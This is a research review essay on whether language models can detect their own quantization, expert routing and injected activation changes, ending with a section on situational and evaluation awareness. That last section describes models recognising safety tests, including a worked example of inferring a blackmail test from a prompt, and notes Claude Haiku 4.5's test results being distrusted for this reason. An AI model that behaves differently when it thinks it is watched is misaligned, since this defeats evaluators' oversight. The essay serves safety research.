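Anosognosia is a neurological condition in which patients don't recognize their own impairment. Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026), in *Anosognosia in LLMs*, asked whether language models have something similar when quantization degrades them. They made 8-bit and 4-bit copies of four 16-bit models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 families. They asked each copy whether it had been modified, whether its weights were quantized, and whether they were 16-bit, 8-bit or 4-bit. Each question came in 240 versions, with the answer options in varying order.

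The models could not tell whether they had been quantized. The 8-bit copies answered much like the 16-bit originals. Some 4-bit copies, such as those of Qwen3-8B, reported quantization more often, but others hardly changed, and the results varied widely between quantization methods. Izawa and colleagues attribute the changes to general damage rather than awareness. Qwen3-32B, for example, lost 43 points on a test of academic knowledge after 4-bit round-to-nearest (RTN) quantization, and a model that badly damaged may choose different options for many reasons. Showing each copy one of its own earlier answers before asking did not consistently help.

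The researchers next looked for traces of quantization in the models' text. They collected answers to 3,000 questions from a 16-bit copy of each model and from 8-bit and 4-bit copies quantized with GPTQ. They fed all the answers to the 16-bit model and trained a linear probe on its activations to identify which copy had written each answer. Accuracy was just below 40%, against 33% for guessing. With Gemma, the probe recognized 48% of the 4-bit copy's answers but only 30% of the 8-bit copy's.

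Training the 16-bit models to do this themselves barely helped when they saw one answer at a time, with accuracy between 35% and 39%. When they saw answers from all three copies at once and had to pick out a given precision, accuracy rose to between 61% and 63%. They identified the 4-bit answer more than 85% of the time but still confused the other two. So 4-bit quantization detectably changes the text, but detecting the change requires an answer from a higher-precision copy for comparison, which a quantized model in use normally doesn't have.

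The activations revealed far more. The researchers gave all three copies the same prompts and trained probes on the last token's activations. At the embedding layer, which was not quantized, the probes did no better than guessing. Their accuracy was nearly 100% after the first quantized layer and stayed above 80% through the rest of the network. The signal was mainly in the direction of the activation vector. Probes given only the direction did as well as those given the whole vector, while accuracy using only the vector's length was about 60% at best.

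### How a signal can be present and still unreported

Each quantized copy therefore contained clear evidence of its precision but still gave wrong answers about it. This can happen because a probe and a model's answer can use different parts of the same activations. As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose the model's activations just before it answers consist of two numbers, one that represents the question and one that quantization disturbs. They are (3, 0.1) in the 16-bit copy and (3, 0.9) in the 4-bit copy.

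The model scores the answer "16-bit" by multiplying the first number by 1 and the second by 0, then adding the results. It scores "4-bit" the same way, using 0.5 and 0. Both copies give "16-bit" a score of 3 and "4-bit" a score of 1.5, so both answer "16-bit". A probe can separate the copies perfectly by checking whether the second number is above 0.5, but that number doesn't affect the model's answer because both scores multiply it by zero.

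If training changes the second multiplier for "4-bit" from 0 to 4, that answer scores 1.9 in the 16-bit copy and 5.1 in the 4-bit copy, and both copies answer correctly. Ordinary training doesn't reward this change, because developers usually quantize a model after training it, so the training examples never include ones in which the right answer depends on the model's precision. In a real model, many layers lie between the trace and the answer, but the same problem can arise in any of them.

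A model can also learn, during ordinary training, to report information that its activations already contain. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's activations while it read one of nine sentences, then asked it which sentence was affected. Early in pretraining, a probe on its activations identified the sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of base training, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. They also found some trace of the affected sentence in the activations of an untrained network with random weights, which could not have learned to use it.

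A signal can affect one part of a model's answer and not another. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B always gave the same yes-or-no answer when asked whether its computation had changed, but it tended to report lower confidence in that answer when the computation had changed (AUC 0.65).

### Training a model to report its precision

Izawa and colleagues then tried to create the missing link by training. As with introspection adapters, they trained one LoRA adapter to work on several versions of a model, here the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit copies. All three copies received the same text, which included an earlier answer written by the 16-bit copy and a question about their bit-width. The correct answer was different for each copy, so the adapter could succeed only by using the differences between the copies.

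Accuracy passed 90% within 600 training steps and reached 100% in all four models, including on 20 wordings of the question left out of training. As a control, the researchers trained an adapter on three identical 16-bit copies labeled as if they had different precisions. Its accuracy never rose above chance, which confirms that the answer could not be inferred from the text.

The adapters had been trained on GPTQ with a group size of 128. They labeled every 8-bit copy made with AWQ or RTN as 16-bit. Even with GPTQ, changing the group size to 64 or 256 cut accuracy sharply. Training on both GPTQ and AWQ did not produce an adapter that worked on other methods. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the adapters had learned to match particular traces to particular labels rather than to recognize quantization.

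Its answers to related questions support this. After training, the 8-bit and 4-bit copies called themselves quantized more often, but so did the 16-bit copies. A model that understood "4-bit" as a fact about its weights should have been able to infer that it was quantized, and a model that gave "16-bit" as its precision should have inferred that it was not. Reasoning in writing before answering might have helped the models make this connection, but the researchers did not allow it.

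*Do You Feel Dizzy?* describes a harder version of the task, with nine number formats. Three of them store essentially the same weights and differ only in how the computer does the arithmetic. An ordinary Qwen3 model picked the right format 11.5% of the time, which is about chance. Adding neurons trained to report the format raised this to 61%, but the model still couldn't tell the four most precise formats apart.

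The researchers then built the missing signal into the model. They added a special token near the start of every conversation and chose its stored values to round differently in each format. They also added an attention head to carry the result to later tokens, and trained only the neurons that turn this signal into words. With this design, the Qwen model correctly named its format in 99.9% of trials and a Llama model in 98.9%.

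These reports depend on the signal. When the researchers removed it from a second Qwen model built the same way, correct answers fell from all 216 to 71. When they replaced it with the signal for another format, the model named that format 86–87% of the time, except at the coarsest precision, where its answers did not follow the new signal. These results are much stronger evidence of grounding than accuracy alone.

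Even so, the models misnamed formats they had not trained on. The signal indicates which format is in use but not how coarse it is, so the models give an unfamiliar format the name of a familiar one. They also need calibration for each *backend*, the software and hardware that carry out the arithmetic. On three other backends, they were right in only 44–78% of trials. One of these backends multiplies 32-bit weights at 16-bit precision, so a model cannot distinguish the two formats from its own computations.

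### Questions about the current computation

Precision is a property of a whole copy of a model, whereas *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) describes training models to answer questions about what happened inside them at a particular token. Proprioception is the sense that tells people where their limbs are without looking. Geiping prefers the term to "introspection" because proprioception refers to states that exist whether or not anyone reports them and that an outsider can check with the right instruments.

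The questions fall into three groups. Some are about routing, such as which expert the router in layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". Others are about the model's predictions for the next token. They ask for its third most likely choice, for example, or for its *entropy*, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

If the model gives four tokens a 25% chance each, the entropy is 2 bits, and if it is certain of one token, the entropy is zero. The remaining questions use the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations to get a next-token prediction from that layer. One asks for the *decision depth*, the earliest layer at which the model's top prediction matches its final prediction.

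Training changes the model's weights, so it also changes the right answers about routing. If researchers recorded the routing for "cat" beforehand and trained on that record, they would soon be rewarding the model for describing a computation it no longer performs. The model could only do well by learning which expert usually goes with which text. Geiping therefore took every label from the same forward pass (one run of the text through the network) that he used to compute the training loss.

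Training began with fixed questions and answer templates. In a second stage, the model replied to an ordinary prompt, was asked about a token in the conversation, and answered in its own words. Training then corrected the answer to match the current label. Geiping later looked at cases where the right answer had changed during training. The trained models mostly gave the current answer, not the old one.

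### What the models learned

A model could still do fairly well by memorizing which expert usually handles each word. Geiping measured how well this works with a lookup table that gives the most common answer for the same token, question type, layer and rank. During training, examples the table got right counted a tenth as much as the others, which discouraged the model from learning the same shortcut. The table also served as a baseline in testing. The main model, LFM2.5-8B-A1B, has 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses four of them for each token.

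| Question | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked expert in a layer | 3.1% | 19.0% | 62.8% |
| Expert at a given rank | 3.1% | 8.6% | 26.5% |
| Top expert's share of the routing weight | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.4% |
| Nearest word with the same top expert | under 0.01% | 19.8% | 35.7% |
| Next token at a given rank | under 0.01% | 9.1% | 38.2% |
| Top prediction other than the token that followed | under 0.01% | 14.1% | 67.9% |
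| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0% | 26.3% | 36.1% |
| Entropy of the next-token prediction | 5.6% | 21.8% | 53.8% |
| Logit lens: token at a given rank | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 13.9% |
| Logit lens: probability of the token that followed | 1.0% | 76.5% | 78.1% |
| Logit lens: entropy | 5.6% | 18.8% | 24.5% |
| Decision depth | 4.2% | 40.2% | 42.1% |

Each of these results comes from a model trained on one group of questions. The top expert, the alternative next token and the entropy were clearly learnable. A model trained only on the top-expert question did better on it, at 70.5%, and got 62.5% right where the lookup table failed. Geiping concludes that the top expert's share of the routing weight was not learnable. The highest accuracy in the table is 78.1%, on the logit-lens question about the probability at an earlier layer, but the lookup table scores nearly the same, presumably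 because that probability is usually close to zero. Accuracy on decision depth, another logit-lens question, is almost as close to the lookup table's.

The skill carried over to conversations longer than those in training, and to questions about how the model had answered an earlier routing question. Other mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.6 with 256 experts per layer, also learned to report their routing to some extent. How well they did this for their own replies varied a lot between model families.

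The lookup table is a weak stand-in for an outside observer, who could predict routing better by reading the whole sentence. The table uses only the token, but routing also depends on the words around it. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), the sets of experts that processed the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank" overlapped by only 14–33%. *Does the Same Token Mean the Same State?* (2026) found that the experts a Qwen model used to produce the same end-of-message token differed according to which problem it had been solving.

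The table is even weaker as a baseline for next-token questions. Any good language model can suggest what might have followed "The capital of France is", and its suggestions will often match those of the model in question. Much of the 67.9% in the table may therefore come from general knowledge of language. The fairest comparison would be a second model trained on the same questions and labels about LFM2.5, as in Binder and colleagues' cross-prediction. Without that comparison, the results show that the reports are often accurate, but not that the model has privileged access to the facts it reports.

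### Near-ties and altered routing

Geiping also tested whether the model's report would change when the routing changed but the text stayed the same. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they process a prompt in a batch than when they process it alone. If two experts have almost identical scores, this can change which ranks first. In these cases the model still named one of the two, but its accuracy at identifying the higher-ranked one was effectively at chance.

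This fails Geiping's standard for proprioception, which requires a natural change in the model's state to change its report even when the text is the same. A model that predicted its routing from the text alone would do equally well. But the test is very demanding, because LFM2.5 uses four experts per token. When the top two swap places, both still run with almost the same weights. Hardly anything else in the network changes, so there may be almost nothing for the model to detect.

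Larger changes should be easier to notice, so Geiping also altered the routing deliberately and asked the model which expert had been on top. Although nothing like this had occurred in training, models that had completed the second training stage did significantly better than chance, except when a completely random expert replaced the top one. If the other alterations favored experts that the router already ranked highly, a model could beat chance by naming a plausible expert for the text, which would also explain why it failed with a random one. Alternatively, a random expert may disrupt the computation too much for the model to report anything properly.

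### Behavior after routing and prediction training

Some researchers hope that training a model on questions about itself that people can check will make it more reliable on questions they can't. Geiping's models show little sign of this. The original model scored 41.3% on the self-prediction task from Binder and colleagues, and the models that completed both training stages scored 38.4% to 39.9%. Their overall scores on a broad test of situational awareness also fell slightly, from 42.4% to about 41%.

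In that test, the model trained on routing was less likely to claim human attributes, such as the ability to scratch someone's head. It did slightly better on questions about hypothetical sentences and possibly on recognizing evaluations. Measures of honesty and safety stayed broadly the same. Linear probes worked about equally well before and after training, although Geiping had wondered whether a model that can report its internal states would become easier for researchers to interpret.

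Training on next-token questions made the model more likely to report that a concept had been injected into its activations, but no better at detecting when this had happened. When Geiping injected concepts, the original model never reported noticing anything. The trained model reported an injection in 20.6% of the trials that had one and 34.9% of the trials that had none.

Some versions of the model became considerably worse at other tasks, although Geiping describes the training as compatible with preserving a model's other abilities. Scores fell from 88.8% to 77.8% on a set of math problems after routing training, and from 68.5% to 39.0% on trivia questions after logit-lens training. Geiping expects better training settings to fix such losses. For now, some of the behavioral changes could be side effects of damage to the model, unrelated to access to its internal states.

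### Whether training produces a general self-concept

Both studies show that a short period of training can connect a model's answers to internal facts it previously couldn't report. The quantization study shows this more cleanly because its three copies received identical text, so the difference in their answers had to come from inside the model. In Geiping's study, the text varies along with the routing, and the model may be using both. But his questions have far more possible answers, and the right one changes with every token and layer, so memorizing a few labels is a much less plausible explanation.

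Neither study shows that a model has a general concept of its own architecture. Someone who understands what a 4-bit model is can recognize that a new 4-bit format is coarser than 16-bit and that a model using it is quantized. Izawa and colleagues' adapters could do neither. The model in *Do You Feel Dizzy?* had a far more reliable signal but still gave unfamiliar formats the wrong names. On Singh and colleagues' view, even a perfect report could come from an ordinary computation on the activations, without the model representing those activations as its own.

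Geiping's models generalized further, but mostly to the same questions asked in new places. When trained on all twelve question types together, they were about as accurate as before on the top-expert question, at 62.4%, but their accuracy on entropy fell from 53.8% to 42.5%. Training on all the types together might have helped with each one if they drew on a shared understanding of the network. These results are only weak evidence against a shared understanding, because a model that trains on twelve types of question sees fewer examples of each.

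The wording of the training questions makes it harder to test whether a model has a general self-concept. A question about "layer 17 of your mixture-of-experts network" reveals that the model is a mixture of experts and has a layer 17. After thousands of such questions, a model could correctly describe its architecture and estimate its depth fairly well from the prompts alone. To rule this out, researchers could train a model on questions about only some of its layers, labeled with arbitrary names instead of numbers, and then ask how many layers it has.

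## Detecting changes to internal states

A model can answer some of Geiping's routing questions correctly from the text alone. In concept injection experiments, the model can't use the text to detect a change, because the prompt is the same whether or not the experimenter has changed the model's activations. If the model reports a change more often when there has been one, it must be getting that information from its own computation.

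It is harder to tell what the information consists of. The change might make the word "yes" more likely regardless of the question. It might also just put the model in an unusual state, as a strange prompt could. Most later experiments try to distinguish between these possibilities.

### Concept injection in Claude

Lindsey ran the original experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded one layer's activations just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. In a new conversation, he multiplied this vector, v, by a chosen strength, α, and added it to the activations, h, at the same layer:

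h′ = h + αv

In that conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. The yes-or-no question matters because, if Lindsey had asked only what the model was thinking about, a vector for "love" could have made it finish the sentence "I am thinking about" with "love" even if nothing in the model had registered its own state beforehand.

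A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and reported an injection before using the word for that concept. If the order didn't matter, a model could succeed by noticing an odd word in its own reply and inferring the injection from it, as any reader could. In one failed trial, the model denied detecting anything, wrote that its state felt like its "typical amphitheaters", and only then changed its answer.

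Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was roughly two-thirds of the way through the network. The publicly released models reported no injections in 100 control trials, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below about 3%. The study doesn't cover the much stronger models Anthropic has released since.

When the model failed, it usually denied detecting an injected concept. Even then, the vector sometimes clearly affected the reply. With "ocean" injected, the model wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm. At high injection strengths, the concept dominated the reply, and a model with "dust" injected described a speck of dust as if it could see one.

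Lindsey checked whether the vectors push the model toward "yes" and found that they did not make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. In case the model was reporting injections only as an excuse to mention the word, he also tried a prompt that invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger before the model noticed any, and even then it noticed them in only 9 of 100 trials.

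The explanation in the prompt seems to help a lot. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injection to the model. He put a random word, such as "bread", into the model's side of the conversation and asked whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector while the model read the preceding sentence, it more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes made up a reason for it. Injecting the vector after the word had appeared did not have a similar effect. This suggests that the model compares the word with its activations from before the word appeared. The effect was strongest at a different layer from the one that worked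 best for detection, and Lindsey concludes that models have several narrow mechanisms instead of one general ability.

### The circuit behind a detection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for the mechanism behind such detections in open models, mainly Gemma 3 27B. Gemma detected about 39% of injections across 500 concepts, with no false alarms.

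The researchers first tested whether the model detects some vectors only because they point in a direction that makes it answer "yes". If the model reported an injection whenever u · v was large enough, for some fixed direction u, then a vector and its opposite could never both trigger a report, because reversing the vector reverses the sign of u · v. They took pairs of easily detected concepts, A and B, and injected both A − B and B − A. The model detected both in 23.3% of pairs, so a single direction can't explain the whole effect, though it does account for a good part of it.

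Macar and colleagues then traced a two-stage circuit of *features*, which are patterns of activity that a separate tool picks out of a layer's computation. In the layers just after the injection, a very large number of features respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger, each to its own range of directions. These features, which they call evidence carriers, suppress "gate" features in later layers. The gate features normally make the model answer no.

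When the researchers reset the most important gates during an injection to the level they have without one, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates in an ordinary run their values from an injected run, the model reported up to 25.1% of these ordinary runs as injections. Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming the concept. When made to guess, the model still named it 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%, so it must identify concepts largely by another path.

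This circuit seems to develop in post-training. After supervised fine-tuning, OLMo 3.1 32B reported an injection 11.5 percentage points less often when there was one than when there wasn't. After direct preference optimization, it reported an injection 9.8 points more often when there was one. The subject matter of the preference data made little difference, since training on any one domain produced some ability to detect injections.

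The essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that there is little reason to expect introspection from pretraining, which rewards a model for predicting other people's text, or from preference training, which rewards answers people like. The OLMo result bears on this argument because it shows that training can produce injection detection without aiming at it. But the essay also allows that a model might usefully learn to notice odd combinations of concepts, and argues that representing its own states would take several more steps.

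Post-training also appears to hide some of the ability. Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, on the theory that models learn to deny having thoughts. At a lower injection strength, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They also trained a single vector that, when added to the activations in every trial, raised detection by about 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false alarms. The detection rates of unmodified models are therefore a poor measure of how much information is available to them.

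### Detecting an injection without knowing its content

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections but named the concept correctly in only 1.3% to 13.9% of trials.

Of the model's 4,733 wrong guesses that named a specific concept, 74.8% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models could partly read the injected vector, their wrong guesses should be closer to the injected concept, such as "cake" for "bread".

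Correctly naming the injected concept is weak evidence that the model read the vector, because a vector for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely in whatever the model writes. When Lederman and Mahowald stopped the injection just before Qwen's reply, Qwen detected injections about as often but mentioned the concept much less when the injection was in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into a reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words at one layer. When the researchers put the concept word in one of Qwen's earlier turns, correct naming rose by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4.

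They conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the model can detect that something was injected but can't identify what it was. The detection rate still depends on which vector is injected. Macar and colleagues found that Gemma detected the vector for "trees" 97% of the time and never detected the one for "monuments".

The controls in this study are less reassuring than Lindsey's. Qwen gave no false alarms in 30 control trials, but so small a sample is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. During injections at many layers, it was as likely to report that *another* model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Lederman and Mahowald then focused on settings where this did not happen. Even there, at one layer and strength, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands in 29% of trials and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into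 a cow in 16.3%. It reported its own injections more often than either of these, so it probably does detect some of them, but much of the raw rate comes from a tendency to agree with strange suggestions.

### Generic anomaly detection

An injection puts a model in a state that its text would not normally produce. A model could learn to respond to unusual states in general, whether an experimenter or a peculiar prompt causes them. It would then pass Lindsey's test without being sensitive to interventions in particular. The only unusual trials in his design are those with injections, so the results can't be used to distinguish the two abilities.

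Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead used the prompt to tell the model repeatedly that it was obsessed with some concept and had to bring it up. Given only the options "injection" and "no injection", Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 10.9% of trials that had one, 48.5% of trials with a manipulative prompt, and none of the trials with neither.

A model in that position has no way to give the right answer, and someone ordered to obsess about apples might reasonably call that an implanted thought. The researchers therefore also ran a version with a third option, for a manipulated prompt. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B with one of two wordings they tried:

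| What the researchers did | Model answered "nothing" | Model answered "injected thought" | Model answered "manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported some kind of interference in about 78% of injection trials and 34% of ordinary ones, so the injections clearly affected its answers. But it attributed the injections to the prompt almost as often as to an injected thought. It answered "injected thought" more often after real injections than after manipulated prompts (40.2% against 17.3%), which hints at some ability to distinguish them. That gap could also arise because the injections were more disruptive.

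Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the two-option test doesn't establish introspection, but they don't claim that these models lack it. They acknowledge that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them, much as people remember a fact but forget where they learned it. The circuit in Gemma doesn't settle the question either, because a large set of features that each respond to some kind of disturbance and together override a default "no" is about what one would expect from a general-purpose anomaly detector. Researchers could run Singh and colleagues' manipulative prompts through Gemma to see whether the prompts suppress the same gates.

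### A null result, and training small models

Ferrara found that eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters did not detect changes to their activations. Ferrara altered the activations in several ways, such as scaling them or adding noise, while the models worked on ordinary benchmark questions, then asked the models whether their computation had changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered runs and sham runs, in which nothing had changed, the models' answers distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.5007, almost exactly chance.

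Two further checks show that the changes did leave a detectable signal. Linear probes on the activations of two of the models detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. After Ferrara fine-tuned one model on 400 altered and 400 sham runs, the model correctly classified all 100 new runs of each kind, even though the new changes were in directions it had not been trained on.

The null result covers less than the 11,216 pairs suggest, because they come from just two models with about 7 billion parameters. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer every time, so it would score exactly 0.5 whatever its activations contained. According to Ferrara's documentation for the *OWMI* software, only one of the eight models had a random control that disturbed the computation as much as the main intervention did. That would be a serious problem for a positive result, but it matters little here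 because no model beat the sham runs.

Small models do better when the question isn't yes-or-no. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) began by confirming that yes-or-no answers are uninformative for Llama 3.1 8B. Injections raised the model's tendency to say yes by almost the same amount whether the question was about an injected thought or about whether the moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of injection layer and strength, the increases for the two questions had a correlation of 0.999.

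They then injected a concept into one of several numbered sentences and asked the model which sentence it was in. A general tendency to answer "yes" can't improve accuracy on this task. With five sentences to choose from, the 8-billion-parameter model chose correctly about 88% of the time at its best setting, but the 1-billion-parameter model did no better than chance. Fine-tuning on examples of the task with ten sentences raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 9.6% to 60.6%.

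The small model also improved at a task it had not trained on, judging which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. Hahami and colleagues suggest this means it learned something general. Its average accuracy on the task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would get 50%, so the average shows little skill. The trained model reached 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, though the researchers picked that combination after seeing the results.

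Finding the altered sentence may also be easier than it seems. In the untrained network that Rubin and colleagues tested, a linear probe could identify which of nine sentences had been altered 37.2% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. The architecture carries a trace of the injection forward, and training only has to connect that trace to an answer. Small differences in the setup also have a large effect on accuracy. The fully pretrained model was 89.6% accurate for injections at the first layer, but only 37.7% accurate for equally strong injections six layers later.

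By default, models can detect an injection without identifying the concept, but training can improve their ability to name it. Macar and colleagues describe work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned a model to detect up to 95.5% of injections and name 71.2% of concepts it had not trained on, with no false alarms.

### Describing activations

In other experiments, researchers ask models to describe what their activations contain, without disturbing those activations. Singh and colleagues re-analyzed two of these experiments, in which a model learns from a few labeled examples to predict labels computed from its own activations.

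One study gave a model prompts that contradicted facts, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. The researchers measured how strongly the model's activations encoded "Paris" and "Rome" as it answered. They sorted each measurement into one of three levels and asked the model to predict the level. Singh and colleagues trained their layer-0 probes to predict the same levels from the names "France" and "Rome" alone.

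| Accuracy at predicting the level | Llama 3 70B, known answer | Llama 3 70B, false claim | Gemma 3 27B, known answer | Gemma 3 27B, false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe that sees two names | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The probe matched or beat the model in every case, even though it wasn't given the rest of the prompt. Singh and colleagues suspect that it detects how well known the names are. The comparison somewhat favors the probe, which learned from 450 examples while the model learned from 30. The probe's results still show that predicting the labels doesn't require access to deeper states.

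In their other re-analysis, the probe and the model had the same number of examples, and the probe again did at least as well. The labels came from the main direction of variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations as it processed short moral scenarios. When the researchers shuffled the labels for a related task, so that they no longer followed the scenarios' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always giving the most common label.

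Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) made the comparison with other models directly in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They took features from Llama 3.1 8B that respond to a recognizable kind of text, such as the names of cities, and trained several models to describe them. Each model received a feature's vector in place of a word in its prompt, and its descriptions were scored against reference ones. They also had the models describe whole activations, and measured how well a simulator could use each description to predict where the vector would be active.

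| Model that describes Llama 3.1 8B | Match with reference descriptions (0–100) | Score on whole activations (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with aligned activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The 8-billion-parameter model described itself better than a model almost nine times its size described it. It also learned faster than Qwen, reaching at least 71% of its final scores with 0.8% of the training data. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But Llama 3 8B, the previous release in the same family, did just as well, and it has no access to the newer model's computation. Performance seems to depend on how similar the two models' activations are. The last row supports this, since the large model improved considerably after the researchers trained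 a conversion between its activations and the small model's.

Two other tasks did not include a comparison with such a closely related model. In the first, Qwen3-8B learned to predict how its answer would change if researchers replaced some of its activations with those from another sentence. It got 64.0% exactly right, while a Llama model trained on the same data got 54.1%. In the second, the change was that researchers removed a hint from the prompt, and Qwen got 83.4% right to Llama's 58.1%. Before training, Qwen got less than 10% right on each task.

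Singh and colleagues attribute such advantages to architecture, because a model already works with its own kind of activations while another model has to translate them. The feature task also differs more fundamentally from introspection, because the researchers give the model a vector and ask what it means, so the model never has to find out anything about what it is currently computing.

### Why noticing a disturbance reveals little about architecture or training

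The injection experiments are good evidence that some models have an internal channel. When the text is held fixed, information about their activations still affects their answers, and in Gemma researchers can trace part of the route. By default, the channel conveys little more than that something is unusual, and it often fails to convey that.

Such a detector responds to departures from a model's normal state. The number of layers is the same in every computation, so it never produces a departure. Neither does pretraining, because it determined what is normal for the model. The vector that Macar and colleagues trained shows how a lasting change can go undetected. It is added to Gemma's activations in every trial, but the model still denied any injection in the control trials, as the training had rewarded it for doing.

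Recent fine-tuning is a less clear case. Wang and colleagues found a nearly constant vector in their fine-tuned model, much like one an experimenter injects, so a freshly fine-tuned model might detect its adapter as an injected thought. Researchers could test this by asking the model whether it detects an injected thought, with the adapter switched on and off. If the answers differed, the model would have correctly inferred that someone had changed it, but it would typically misidentify the change, with a guess such as "apple".

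Similarly, a model could detect a change to its architecture without knowing what the architecture is. Suppose researchers removed ten layers from a 64-layer model and it reported that something was wrong. It would still not know whether 54 layers remained or 20. To know that, it would need some internal quantity that varies with depth and a learned mapping from that quantity to a number of layers. Geiping's models learned mappings of this kind for expert routing only through training on routing questions.

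## Consequences for situational awareness

Situational awareness requires a model to hold a true belief about itself, recognize its present circumstances, and act differently because of both. A model can do one of these without going on to the next. For example, it may know its name, or even its number of layers, without recognizing what kind of conversation it is in. Sahoo and colleagues describe a model that infers it is in a safety evaluation, recalls that developers retrain systems that fail, and concludes that failing could lead to its own modification. Even if every inference is correct, the model has no reason to act on the conclusion unless it also has some preference about being modified.

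A model can recognize a test from documents and its prompt alone, without privileged access. Suppose a system prompt tells a model that it is Claude, made by Anthropic, and the model has learned from its training data that Anthropic tests Claude with invented scenarios that tempt it to commit blackmail. The model is now handling email for an unfamiliar company, and one message reveals an executive's secret. It can conclude that this is probably a test. A person or another company's model could reach the same conclusion from the same documents and prompt.

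Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of scenarios about blackmail, murder and financial crime. According to its explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), the model had often stated that it was in a test, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior there to represent what it would do in a real situation.

### How well models recognize tests

*Evaluation awareness* is the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Researchers usually measure it by showing a model a transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real chats and coding sessions. Because models respond differently to different wordings of the question, the researchers chose up to five of 20 wordings for each model. AUCs ranged from 0.76 for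 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A model judging whether a transcript comes from an evaluation reads a finished conversation, often one that another model wrote, and it has no special insight into transcripts from its own family. When six models judged one another's real conversations, they called them evaluations about equally often whether the writer came from their own family (50%) or another (52%). However, every judge found Claude Opus 4.5's conversations the most like ordinary use, and the writer's identity explained 11% of the variation in scores. A model's measured evaluation awareness therefore depends partly on which model wrote the conversations used as examples of ordinary use.

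More than half of these transcripts are tests, but tests are presumably a much smaller share of a deployed model's conversations. Suppose, for illustration, that a model flags 80% of tests and 20% of ordinary conversations. If half of all conversations are tests, 80% of the flagged conversations are tests. If only one in 100 is a test, about 4% of the flagged conversations are. In that case, a model that changed its behavior whenever it flagged a conversation would do so mostly with real users, and its developer might notice.

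Small open models are worse at this. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 models of up to 32 billion parameters on 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four beat chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions raised its AUC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size raised it by about 0.07.

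*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of abilities in 18 models and 36 people, who were engineers, PhD students and high-school students. One task, Stage Judgement, has 1,200 questions that show a text and ask at what stage a model would probably encounter it, such as pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation or deployment. One of the texts is a request for keywords for the abstract of a paper on video analysis. Random guessing would get 27.8% right. Stage Judgement was the only ability in the human comparison on which the median model beat the people.

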